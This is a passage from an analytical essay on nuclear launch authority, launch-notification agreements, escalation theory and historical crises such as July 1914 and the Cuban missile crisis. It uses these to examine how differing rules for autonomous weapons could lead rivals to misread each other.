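Nuclear forces, by contrast, may not fire until an order comes from the top. The political scientist Peter Feaver described the resulting always/never problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want the weapons always to fire on a valid order, even if an attack has wrecked the capital, and never to fire otherwise, whether through accident, theft or a rogue officer. Code locks, rules requiring two people to act together and separate storage of warheads help prevent unauthorized or accidental launches, but any of them could also stop a legitimate one. Pre-delegation, which authorizes subordinates in advance to fire, helps ensure that the weapons can be used after such an attack, but it lets more people make the decision.

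Feaver expected states to decide who may order fire based on how quickly an enemy could destroy their weapons or leaders, and how much the leaders trust their own military. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, and trusts the crews. A leader who fears both a sudden strike and his own generals takes a risk whether he delegates the authority to fire or keeps it himself.

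All eight governments below have published something about who gives the order, and none has published everything.

| State | Who may order use | What is public about delegation or a lost leader | What outsiders infer or do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President alone | A legal line of succession; declassified records of pre-delegation under Eisenhower | Whether any commander holds advance authority today |
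| Russia | President | Officials have confirmed that the Perimeter system exists | Role of the defence minister and chief of the General Staff; Perimeter's condition |
| China | Central Military Commission, under Xi Jinping | A pledge never to use nuclear weapons first | Whether Xi can act alone; how many warheads sit on missiles |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | A sealed letter of instructions on each missile submarine | What the letters contain; whether crews need any code from London |
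| France | President | The constitution names who stands in for a president | Plans for a strike that kills both |
| India | Political council under the prime minister | A 2003 statement that alternate chains of command exist | Who is in them |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority, under the prime minister | Officials insist on central control | How far the army decides; wartime control of short-range missiles |
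| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | A 2022 law on automatic retaliation; a 2026 power to delegate | Whether Kim has delegated; whether the plans would work |

Analysts worry that Pakistan might give field commanders authority to launch the Nasr, a missile first tested in 2011 and meant to stop an invading Indian army. Its range is roughly 60 to 70 kilometres, so it would have to be near the front, where Indian troops might overrun it or cut its communications. Its commanders would therefore have a reason to ask for launch authority early. Pakistani officials say that control would stay central even then, and no public evidence shows that they have delegated it in advance. Analysts infer the risk from the missile's range and the likely speed of the fighting. In November 2025, a constitutional amendment created a new strategic commander, drawn from the army. This strengthens the army's formal position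 but does not show that launch authority has moved to the field.

#### Perimeter

The Soviet Union designed Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", to respond to a strike on its leaders. In most accounts, Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the system would detect a nuclear attack, notify the General Staff and look for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets carrying the launch order. On this account, Perimeter pre-delegated launch authority, but some people would still have had to act. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. An American system also relayed launch orders automatically, but only after a person had activated it.

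Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders less likely to launch on an uncertain warning, because they could expect retaliation even if they were killed. But Moscow kept the system secret during the Cold War, so it could not deter an American planner who believed that killing the leadership would prevent retaliation.

#### North Korea's automatic strike

In September 2022, North Korea publicized a law that orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces places its nuclear command system "in danger". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* explains that North Korea is using the clause to warn South Korea and the United States, which have rehearsed strikes on its leadership, that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent nuclear retaliation.

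"Automatically" probably means that people would follow a prepared order, not that a computer would decide. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) points out that the same law has a command organisation, staffed by Kim's appointees, assist him from decision to execution. It concludes that Kim would most likely prepare an order in advance, with targets already chosen, for people to carry out without reconsidering it, so that the decision would remain his even after his death. The alternatives it considered included naming a successor, who could become a rival, and giving the military conditional authority in case Kim lost contact with his forces, which would require him to trust his generals.

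In 2026, North Korea moved, at least on paper, towards delegating the use of its nuclear weapons. Under Article 89 of its revised constitution, Kim commands the nuclear forces and "may also delegate" their use to the state's nuclear command organisation. South Korea released a copy in May, and North Korea itself posted the text on 11 November (Cole 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy*, in the Korea JoongAng Daily, confirms that the published version includes the power to delegate.

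Analysts disagree about how much this changes. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls it the first mention of delegation in North Korean nuclear command, and suggests that Kim needs to delegate because his mobile launchers could lose touch with headquarters. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the article probably makes an old plan public, and traces devolved authority to the 2022 law, though 38 North's earlier analysis found nothing in that law about passing launch authority to a successor. In a crisis, someone with delegated authority must judge what is happening, perhaps from a bunker with no working telephones, whereas someone carrying out a prepared order has nothing to decide. Analysts in a 2022 Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News, *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including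 preemptive*, warned that delegating to lower commanders could raise the chance of a catastrophic miscalculation.

Even a published rule can be misread. In May 2026, IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* presented the automatic strike as a new constitutional provision, using nearly the same words as the 2022 law. Article 89 of the constitution, as the Institute for the Study of War quotes it, does not contain those words.

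A conventional incident could also turn nuclear under the 2022 law, which does not require the attack on the command system to be nuclear or specify how much danger the system must be in. Suppose an autonomous drone, sent to destroy air-defence radars, hit a communications site that also served the nuclear forces. The drone's owners might regard this as a minor targeting error, while North Korean officers might believe that the condition for the automatic strike had been met. No such case is known, and Kim would presumably try to find out more before risking his country's destruction, but if he were out of contact, someone else would have to interpret the clause.

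#### Pledges of human control

The United States, Britain and France have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon pledged to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The three governments made a similar commitment that year in a joint paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Trump and Xi discussed a broader understanding on military AI. Russia has made no publicly known pledge comparable to these.

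The 2022 pledges cover information as well as the final order, but they don't define which actions are "critical", and outsiders can't check whether a government keeps them. They are also statements of policy that a later government can change.

Horowitz gives reasons to expect most states to keep humans in control of retaliation. Leaders dislike limiting their own choices, and those who are confident that their weapons would survive a first strike gain little by automating the response. States without that confidence would be the exceptions. Horowitz also warns that if AI makes conventional war faster, leaders may fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision, and so delegate the authority to fire in advance.

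### What allies may show one another

Whoever has authority to order fire must decide using the information available, some of which belongs to other countries. American offices mark secret information to show who may see it. "NOFORN" excludes all foreigners, while "REL TO" permits only the countries listed after it. An ally that receives a document normally needs the originating office's consent to pass it on. These rules protect sources and work tolerably well for a written report that an analyst can edit before sharing it, but they work badly for a radar track that will be useless in a minute.

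AI makes it harder for allies to share intelligence, according to Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Allies have usually shared finished intelligence, such as a briefing that gives a missile site's location without revealing how it was found. But software that recognises missile sites needs many raw images and technical data about them, which reveal what a country's sensors can and cannot see. Governments also worry about how recipients will use the intelligence. Turkey, for example, may have attacked Kurdish forces in Syria using intelligence shared for operations against Islamic State.

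After governments agree to share data, someone still has to find it, move it off a classified network and convert it to a format the ally can use. The US military struggles to do this even internally, because it keeps its drones' video on several networks in different formats, and contractors regard some of the data their equipment collects as their property.

Sharing more data also carries a risk. If several allies train targeting software on pooled images, a rival can break into the least protected network and plant false images. Every ally's software might then mistake a civilian building for a military one. Lin-Greenberg also describes faked audio or video of a commander giving orders, which could fool officers more easily in a coalition because they may not know one another's voices or procedures.

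A missing message between allies tends to make a harmless object look hostile, as B's boat and C's aircraft both did to A's patrol boats in the strait. Real air-defence crews have mistaken allied aircraft for hostile ones. The rival, B, could also misread what happened. It would see that the allies' aircraft had watched the whole encounter and that their boat had opened fire, and might reasonably assume that the boat had the aircraft's information.

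### What rivals tell one another about launches

Rivals share far less, but several announce missile tests in advance, so radar crews know to expect them. For the first few minutes, a test launch can look the same on radar as the start of an attack.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under it by early 2023, many about where missiles and bombers were. Most of these exchanges stopped in 2023, because Russia suspended its participation in February and the United States began withholding its own notifications in June. Both countries continued to notify each other of launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

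| Arrangement | Parties | What they announce |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 launch agreement | United States, Russia | Launches of long-range land-based and submarine ballistic missiles, at least 24 hours ahead, with launch and impact areas |
| 1989 exercise agreement | United States, Russia | One major exercise with heavy bombers each year, 14 days ahead |
| Hague Code of Conduct (2002), voluntary | Over 140 states, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India | Launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets |
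| 2005 agreement | India, Pakistan | Flight tests of ballistic missiles, at least three days ahead |
| 2009 agreement | China, Russia | Certain launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets |

Neither the United States nor Russia is known to have withdrawn from the 1988 agreement, but the joint warning centre they planned a decade later never opened. China, Pakistan and North Korea have not joined the Hague code. The United States and China have no publicly known standing agreement to notify each other of missile launches, though China warned the United States before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

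None of these arrangements covers drones, patrol boats or most cruise missiles. India and Pakistan's agreement did not apply to the cruise missile that India fired into Pakistan by accident in March 2022. A state could therefore comply with every agreement in the table and still send a hundred autonomous aircraft towards a rival's coast without giving notice.

How a state interprets a missing launch notice depends on whether it usually receives one. Russian radar crews expect to hear about American tests, so an unannounced launch would suggest an attack or, at best, deliberate concealment. North Korea seldom gives its neighbours direct notice, so they can infer almost nothing from its silence before another test. A notification agreement reduces false alarms while it works, but it also makes a lost message more alarming. A state that plans to stop sending notices would therefore do better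 to say so beforehand.

### When the machine is at fault

Rivals have almost no comparable arrangements for failures of military AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, but that agreement would not cover A's patrol boat, which carries no nuclear weapon. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, but it is too new to judge.

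Lin-Greenberg found in 2020 that law and doctrine generally did not cover whether a state should respond differently to an AI-enabled attack than to one by a crewed ship or aircraft, or what it should do if the attacker blames a flawed algorithm.

If nobody reports a fault, the other side will probably assume that somebody gave an order, as B's staff did. A's admirals might want to correct this but be unable to until they had learned what their own boat did and why. They would also have reasons to hesitate. If they admitted that the software mistakes a sudden turn for an attack, B would learn how to provoke the boat again, A's public would learn that the navy had bought a faulty weapon, and A might become liable for the deaths.

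If a software failure causes country A's navy to kill someone from country B, even a prompt and honest report might not convince B, since a government that had attacked on purpose would offer the same excuse. B would have more reason to believe A if A had reported smaller faults before the death, including embarrassing ones that B would never have discovered.

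## Theories of how differing rules cause misreading

Much of the theory about how two reasonable governments can end up in a war that neither wants comes from the Cold War and dealt with nuclear bombers and missiles. Writers on autonomous weapons have borrowed heavily from it.

### The burglar downstairs

The American economist Thomas Schelling imagined going downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling described the problem for RAND in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). He asked whether each side's fear could keep increasing the other's if both were rational and understood their situation.

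In his first model, mutual fear of attack cannot build step by step into war. Each side chooses to attack or to wait. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake, and both sides know these chances. If the chance is 20% for each, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both choose to wait. Each knows that the other has reached the same answer, so fear of the other's fear adds no risk. If one side's chance rises above 50%, the other side does better by attacking, and the first side can work this out, so it attacks too. The risk of war then jumps from the original chance of an irrational or mistaken attack straight to certainty.

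The gain from a successful surprise attack strongly affects how much risk of error two sides can tolerate without attacking. If a successful surprise were worth 0.9 and being surprised −0.9, a chance of mistaken attack just above 10% would be enough to make both sides attack. Weapons that favor whoever fires first therefore lower the risk that both sides can tolerate, even if these weapons make no more errors than older ones.

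A spiral appears once Schelling adds a warning system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. A side that demands less evidence before it responds will catch more real attacks, but it will also launch more attacks after false alarms. When one side grows more afraid, it accepts weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which usually gives the other side a reason to accept weaker evidence too. Both sides would be safer if they agreed to demand stronger evidence before responding.

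The two sides would struggle to enforce the agreement. In one version of the model, each side understands the other's equipment but cannot observe what instructions its officers have for interpreting the evidence. Schelling points out that these instructions depend on how long people will wait to be sure and what risks they will accept in an emergency. B's staff have the same difficulty in the strait, where they can see the gun on A's patrol boat but not the threshold at which its software treats a turn as an attack. Schelling advised states to work on what the other side can see, for example by visibly reducing their own ability to attack by surprise, or even by paying to improve a rival's warning system.

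The model is about all-out war, as Schelling says, not a border clash. It doesn't explain why B's staff misread the first shots. It better fits the version of the scenario in which they understand A's rule and plan to sink the patrol boats early.

### When two alert systems become one

In April 1978, two Soviet submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast, where their missiles could have hit bomber bases and Washington with very little warning. The United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed some aircraft, partly to show Moscow that it had noticed. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected the response almost immediately, and the submarines soon moved back out.

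In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, the political scientist Paul Bracken uses the episode to show how each side's warning system had come to react to the other's. It ended well in peacetime, but in a crisis Soviet officers might have taken the dispersing bombers for the start of an attack and raised their own alert, which American sensors would have picked up. Each side would have seen its own moves as precautions and the other's as threats. Bracken compares alerts to a ratchet that moves easily in only one direction, and believes that successive mobilisations led Europe into war in the same way in 1914.

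The process is fast because of what he calls tight coupling, in which a disturbance in one part of a system quickly spreads through the rest. In 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip produced a false warning of a missile attack. Crews readied about a hundred B-52 bombers, and the American Pacific commander's airborne command post took off from Hawaii.

Bracken did not expect a single fault like this to start a war. He thought this had become much less likely over the previous 25 years, because each layer of the system checked the others. He worried more about several faults or surprises arriving together during a crisis, when a high alert has already removed some of the checks. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet leaving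 the Black Sea. The jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a planned exercise. But because the reports had arrived together, they seemed to confirm one another.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more general theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents*. He argued that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone understands it. In a system with both properties, serious accidents will eventually happen however careful the staff are. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

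When A's and B's boats come within range of each other's sensors, they arguably become one system of this kind, which neither navy designed or can test as a whole. But the theory does not predict how often such a system will fail, and a long period without disaster does not refute it. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, observes that people who credit luck for the absence of an accidental nuclear war will see AI as inherently risky, while people who credit planning and training may find the risk manageable.

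Neither Bracken's argument nor Perrow's requires the two sides to have different rules. Two navies with identical procedures could raise each other's alert levels. Different procedures make this worse if each staff interprets the other's actions by its own. For example, if B disperses its boats only before an attack, its officers may think A is preparing to attack when A's software carries out a routine evening dispersal.

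### Threats that nobody meant to make

In Schelling's example, a householder fears a shot that the burglar may never fire. The political scientist Barry Posen studied cases in which the damage is real but the victim misjudges its purpose. During a conventional war, one side might destroy something the other needs for its nuclear forces, either without realising its nuclear role or without caring much about it. The victim might then conclude that a nuclear attack is coming.

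Johnson summarises Posen's three main causes of such inadvertent escalation. The first is the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make its rivals less safe, partly because they often can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second is the fog of war, the confusion about what is happening. The third is a military doctrine that favours attack.

All three could affect a war that began in the strait. A might send drones to destroy B's coastal radars only to protect its ships. If B also relied on those radars for warning of a nuclear attack, it would see a much larger threat. B's staff would find it even harder to judge A's purpose if they did not know whether a person had chosen the radars or the drones had found them on their own.

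Johnson expects AI to shorten the time for correcting such mistakes. He also describes a paradox in which a new capability makes its owner depend on something vulnerable. If a fleet of uncrewed boats relied on a few satellites for its orders, its enemy would have a reason to destroy the satellites first, and its owner would have a reason to use the boats before losing them.

The two sides may also disagree about how far a conflict has escalated. Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder with recognised rungs, and Johnson argues that AI adds new rungs and shortcuts. Sinking an uncrewed boat may be one of these new rungs. One government might treat it as damage to property and the other as an attack on its navy.

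### What a shot should tell B

B's staff can use Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, to calculate how much they should learn from A's first shot. They need to know how likely a shot would be if A were attacking and how likely if A were not. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose before the encounter B's staff think there is a 5% chance that A is attacking. An attack would produce a shot 90% of the time. Without an attack, the chance of a shot is 1% if A requires a person's approval to fire, and 10% if the boat may fire without it.

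In a thousand such encounters, A would be attacking in 50, and B would see a shot in 45 of them. In the other 950, B would see about 9.5 shots if a person had to approve them and 95 if the boat could fire alone. Real attacks would therefore account for about 83% of shots (45 of 54.5) with human approval and about 32% (45 of 140) under the permissive rule.

B's leaders will retaliate if they think an attack is more likely than not.

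| A's actual rule | What B believes A's rule to be | B's belief in an attack after a shot | B's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat may fire alone | Boat may fire alone | 32% | Holds fire |
| Boat may fire alone | A person must approve | 83%, though the correct figure is 32% | Retaliates |
| A person must approve | A person must approve | 83% | Retaliates |

In the first two rows, A's boat behaves the same way and B's own rule does not change. Only B's false belief about A's rule leads to war. Different rules need not mislead either navy if both know about the difference.

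B could hold fire without being sure which rule A follows. If B's staff thought the two possible rules equally likely, then after a shot they would put the chance that A was attacking at about 46%, and they would still hold fire. They would retaliate only if they were more than about 58% confident that A required human approval. A public statement that raised some doubt about that requirement could therefore be enough to prevent retaliation.

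A crisis weakens this protection. If B's staff put the chance of an attack above 10% before the encounter, a shot would raise that estimate above 50% even if they knew that the boat could fire on its own. Knowing the rule helps most when relations are fairly calm, which is also when a shot is least likely to start a war.

The last row shows a strict common rule, under which both navies require human approval. Unintended shots would fall from 100 to 10 in a thousand encounters without an attack, but each would look more deliberate, so B would retaliate after every one. Under a permissive rule that B understood, B would never retaliate by mistake, but it would also fail to answer real attacks, and far more sailors would come under fire. The strict rule is still much safer than a permissive rule that B misunderstands, but A would need a way to explain the rare unintended shot.

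The paper in The Forge argues that, for automation in general, the overall error rate matters less than how many errors human supervisors miss and how serious those errors are.

Several shots at once can be especially misleading. Suppose two of A's boats fire, and B knows that both may do so without approval. If their errors were independent, B's belief in an attack would rise from 32% to about 81%. But if the boats run the same software and always make the same mistake together, the second shot adds no information, so the correct figure is still 32%. The four coincidences that American commanders faced in 1956 had separate causes, whereas a single fault could produce four false alarms in a fleet running one program.

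The calculation requires knowing how often A's boats fire by mistake, and Leys doubts that even A could know this. An autonomous weapon may respond to an opponent's machine with a tactic its commanders never foresaw, including a first strike. Making it perfectly predictable would let a more adaptable enemy exploit it. Experience may not help much, because both sides keep replacing their systems, and lessons about two old ones may not apply to their replacements. So A could publish an honest account of its rules and still be unable to tell B whether the right figure is 10% or 2%. At 2%, B's belief after a shot would be about 70%, and B would retaliate.

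B's staff would also have to consider that A might attack deliberately and blame its own software, so they could not assume a 5% chance of attack forever.

### Faster than the capital

B's leaders also have little time to stop the exchange. In another invented example, A's machine answers any attack in 5 seconds, while B's local commander takes 60 seconds to order a reply. One full round of fire then takes 65 seconds. If B's leaders need 30 minutes to learn what has happened and decide what to do, about 27 rounds will have passed before they can intervene. They might correctly decide that the first shot was an accident, but they would still have to explain the rest, most of which were replies that a commander had ordered or a machine had been programmed to fire.

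If A also relied on a commander who took 60 seconds, there would be 15 rounds in the same half hour, compared with 180 if both sides used machines that answered in 5 seconds. The slower side limits how quickly the rounds can follow one another, so the mismatch between the rules is less dangerous here than a common rule that lets both sides' machines reply immediately.

Analysts call a runaway fight between machines a "flash war", after the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading played an essential part. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) describe how one could start between two swarms of armed drones that are close together during a crisis. Each swarm must react to signs of an attack within a split second or risk destruction. Sunlight glinting off metal, an unexpected turn or a malfunction could trigger an attack by one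 swarm, and the other would respond before anyone could check what had happened.

In a civilian example from 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other until a biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually intervened. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices collapse, but no authority has the power to stop two hostile navies.

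The comparison is limited because a price can rise almost indefinitely without using anything up, while boats sink and drones run out of ammunition. A clash between two patrols might therefore end within minutes. It becomes far more dangerous if the machines can call in other forces, or if political leaders treat the wreckage as proof of an attack. Altmann and Sauer show why the first minutes could be uncontrollable, but they do not establish that a major war would follow.

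They also say that this runaway effect does not occur if only one side has autonomous weapons. A flash war is therefore a poor example of the danger of differing rules. The risk of a flash war comes mostly from permissive rules and is greatest when both sides have adopted them.

However, competition may push countries toward the same rules. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for tasks that require faster-than-human reactions, such as cyber defence, but that it might have to reconsider if it faced a competitor more willing to delegate. If B's navy reasoned the same way, it might respond to A's fast boats by dropping its requirement for an officer's approval. The two navies' rules would then no longer differ, and 180 rounds could take place during the half hour in which B's leaders are deciding.

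### Two meanings of deterrence

Governments can also misread each other because they have different ideas about what a military move is for. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that AI may amplify such a difference between Russia and the West.

In Western thinking, deterrence mainly means threatening a response so that an opponent does not act. The usual Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining". It covers nuclear, conventional and non-military steps that Russia takes in advance to hold an opponent back, in peace as well as war. If Russian commanders made a move to restrain NATO, NATO could mistake it for the opening of an attack. Zatsepina reports that Western analysts often assume that Russian strategists think as they do.

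Software could inherit that assumption. Suppose a Western system that advises commanders has learned to treat the early movement of missile units as preparation for war. Even when working as designed, it might confidently warn of war when Russia moves missiles to persuade NATO to stop. The commanders would have less time to question the advice, and might trust it more than a human analyst's because it seemed objective. A Russian system could make the opposite mistake, perhaps by attributing a Western pause to Russian pressure when it was only a delay in Washington.

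This is a conceptual argument, and Zatsepina makes no claims about how Russia actually uses AI in nuclear decisions. The argument does point to a weakness in the idea that information will solve the problem. A 2024 Russian policy document stresses keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. B's ignorance of A's patrol boats was an oversight that a public notice could have corrected, but a state that regards uncertainty as part of its defence has a reason not to issue one.

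Zatsepina also considers how AI might help by analysing complicated situations more accurately, helping leaders to understand a rival's motives and red lines, or training them in simulated crises. She objects that these benefits depend on conditions that rarely exist, such as transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust. That objection seems too broad for training, because a government could teach its own officers how Russian strategists use the word "deterrence" without Russia's cooperation. A good simulation might help the officers remember the lesson, but its value would depend on whether its designers understood Russian thinking better than the officers did.

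### Reasons to doubt that AI must destabilise

Horowitz thinks that both sides have good arguments and that there is not yet enough evidence to decide between them. He thinks many predictions of disaster assume that militaries will act against their own interests. Militaries want weapons that work, and the difficulty of checking AI has been a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Tired, angry or badly trained people also make fatal mistakes, and algorithms might prevent some of these.

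If AI software recognised a missile launch sooner, a president would have longer to consider whether the warning was false. Horowitz also doubts that AI will soon make nuclear forces easy to destroy. A mobile missile launcher can move after a sensor finds it and before a weapon arrives. Small underwater drones have limited power and poor communications, so they would struggle to follow submarines. Nuclear planners already allow for a conventional war that goes badly and leaves them little time.

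Horowitz expects the danger to change as people gain experience. At first they may trust a new system too much and stop looking for its errors, a tendency known as automation bias. After some accidents, they may trust it too little, even as it improves. Eventually their expectations should match what it can do. The risk would be greatest when officials are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults. In missile warning, slightly too much distrust might be useful because it would encourage officers to check the system's alerts.

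These are substantial objections, but they weaken some of the older theories more than others. Better recognition should ease Schelling's problem, because a warning system could detect more attacks without raising more false alarms. But Schelling cautioned that some technical improvements might lead both sides to choose settings that produced more false alarms. The time saved is also useful only if leaders keep it, and faster enemy weapons could eliminate it.

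Better sensors would do much less to reduce the danger Bracken described. In 1978, American sensors correctly detected that the submarines had moved, and Soviet sensors were apparently accurate about the bombers. In a crisis, both sides could have detected these movements accurately and still misunderstood the reasons for them.

Testing only partly addresses Perrow's concern. A navy can test its own boats thoroughly, but Altmann and Sauer point out that it cannot test how they will interact with an enemy's machines, and the runaway exchange would arise from that interaction.

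Horowitz's case is strongest against Posen's account of how a war could turn nuclear. A government confident that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack has less reason to panic if it loses a radar. But he allows an exception for countries whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, since a conventional strike could threaten both.

Almost all of this concerns nuclear forces, which leaders guard more closely than any other weapons. They have less reason to be as careful with a patrol boat. The two sides could also learn very different things from experience. After ten years, A's navy might know precisely how often its boats fire by mistake, while B's staff still assume that an officer ordered every shot.

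## Historical crises in which military procedures clashed

Military procedures clashed long before autonomous weapons existed. One such clash, in July 1914, preceded the First World War. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and at an airfield in Kosovo in June 1999, people stopped the escalation in time, sometimes by luck.

### Mobilisation in July 1914

The great powers of 1914 kept most of their soldiers at home as reservists. Before a war they had to mobilise, which meant calling these men up, equipping them and sending them to the frontier by train. Russia's army could then hold its positions while diplomats talked, but Germany's could not, because its plan combined mobilising with attacking. Special units were to enter Luxembourg and Belgium as soon as the government ordered mobilisation, long before the rest of the army was ready.

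Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and hoped to beat France before Russia's larger, slower army arrived. Its route to France ran through Belgium, past the fortress of Liège. The political scientist Van Evera (1984) explains that the Germans had to take Liège before the Belgians could strengthen its defences or destroy nearby bridges and tunnels. The attack therefore had to be immediate and secret.

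The German generals hid their plan so well that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know about it, and perhaps the Kaiser did not either. German civilians could therefore hardly warn other governments. Bethmann's ultimatum to Russia did not mention that German mobilisation would mean war, and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, gathered from German officials that it would not. British ministers also thought that armies could mobilise and then stop, so they put their efforts into peace schemes that depended on it. The Russians thought they could conceal their own early preparations, but German intelligence soon detected them.

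Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July 1914, after the assassination of the Austrian heir. Over the next two days Russia, which backed Serbia, decided to begin preparing its army. On 28 July Austria declared war on Serbia, and Russian leaders announced that they would mobilise against Austria alone. Their generals then told them that no plan for this existed, and that improvising one would disrupt the railways so badly that Russia could not mobilise against Germany later. The generals may have exaggerated, since they had other reasons to dislike a partial mobilisation. Early on 30 July Bethmann, the German chancellor, demanded that Austria accept a negotiated settlement. Later that day the Tsar ordered a general mobilisation, and on 1 August Germany mobilised and its troops entered Luxembourg.

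Everyone felt short of time. General Joffre, who commanded the French army, warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists.

#### Did the timetables cause the war?

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote in *War by Timetable* (1969) that railway timetables had "imposed" the First World War on Europe's statesmen. In this view, the leaders set off a process that they did not understand and could not stop.

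The American historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the Russians understood the danger of their early military measures fairly well. In Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues' *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a debate among four scholars, he points out that the Russians tried to keep these measures secret, which would have been unnecessary if they had thought them harmless. Germany's plan depended on its head start, and the Russians wanted to reduce that head start before Germany responded. A Russian document from 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm the enemy's fears in the meantime. On 29 July 1914 Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany.

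Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut short negotiations that might have succeeded. The negotiations had become serious only because armies were moving. Until 29 July, Bethmann suspected that Russia was bluffing. That day he learned of Russia's partial mobilisation and began to press Austria for a settlement. The measures that made Russia's threat believable also made war more likely, and Trachtenberg thinks the outcome could easily have been different.

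The political scientist Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, calls the order of the mobilisations a distraction. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local action to punish Serbia, because it expected Russia to become too strong to defeat. Van Evera also doubts that Russia's inflexible plans were decisive, because Germany apparently decided to attack when it had heard only of Russia's partial mobilisation.

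The evidence that Sazonov misunderstood German mobilisation is compatible with much of Trachtenberg's argument. Russian leaders could have expected Germany to respond, and thought war likely, without knowing that German troops would cross a border on the first day. That ignorance probably mattered more in London, where the government wanted peace. Van Evera argues that Britain might have tried harder to restrain Russia if it had known what German mobilisation involved. But Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, thought he could not reasonably ask Russia to stay unprepared while Germany was readier for war.

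Of the three possible causes, the best supported is that Germany's rule of attacking as soon as it mobilised was dangerous whatever Russia did. If Germany had planned to mobilise and wait, as Russia could, the diplomats would have had more time. If Russia had adopted Germany's rule, both armies would have attacked as soon as they mobilised. A shared rule would therefore have helped only if it was Russia's.

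Better information would have had mixed effects. Britain might have pressed Russia to wait, but Russia might have mobilised sooner if it had fully understood the German plan. Publishing the Liège plan might have been the most useful disclosure, because Belgium could then have prepared its defences and ruined the plan, but no German general would have agreed to publish it.

### Cuba, October 1962

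In mid-October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that Moscow remove the missiles. On 27 October, Soviet and American forces had three dangerous encounters that neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had intended.

#### The submarine B-59

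Four Soviet diesel submarines had left for the Caribbean on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. When the US Navy found a submarine near Cuba, its ships and aircraft dropped practice depth charges, about as powerful as hand grenades, to signal it to surface. Kennedy had gone over this procedure with his advisers. The Soviet rule for the nuclear torpedo is less certain. According to a text reposted by Daily Kos (2003) from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the crews' orders allowed them to fire it if depth charges or gunfire holed the hull.

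Washington sent Moscow a description of its signals, but the submarine commanders apparently never received it. *The underwater Cuban Missile Crisis* (Blanton, Burr and Savranskaya, 2012) traces the confrontation over B-59 to this failure. More importantly, the Americans did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). American intelligence also failed to detect the nuclear warheads in Cuba, which were there from 4 October to 1 December, according to the National Security Archive's *CIA map, "Reconnaissance Objectives in Cuba"* (2022).

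Even American crews could be unsure when their own procedure applied. The crew of the USS Speed, which was tracking another of the submarines, reported not trying the surfacing signals because they considered them part of the quarantine, which had been lifted.

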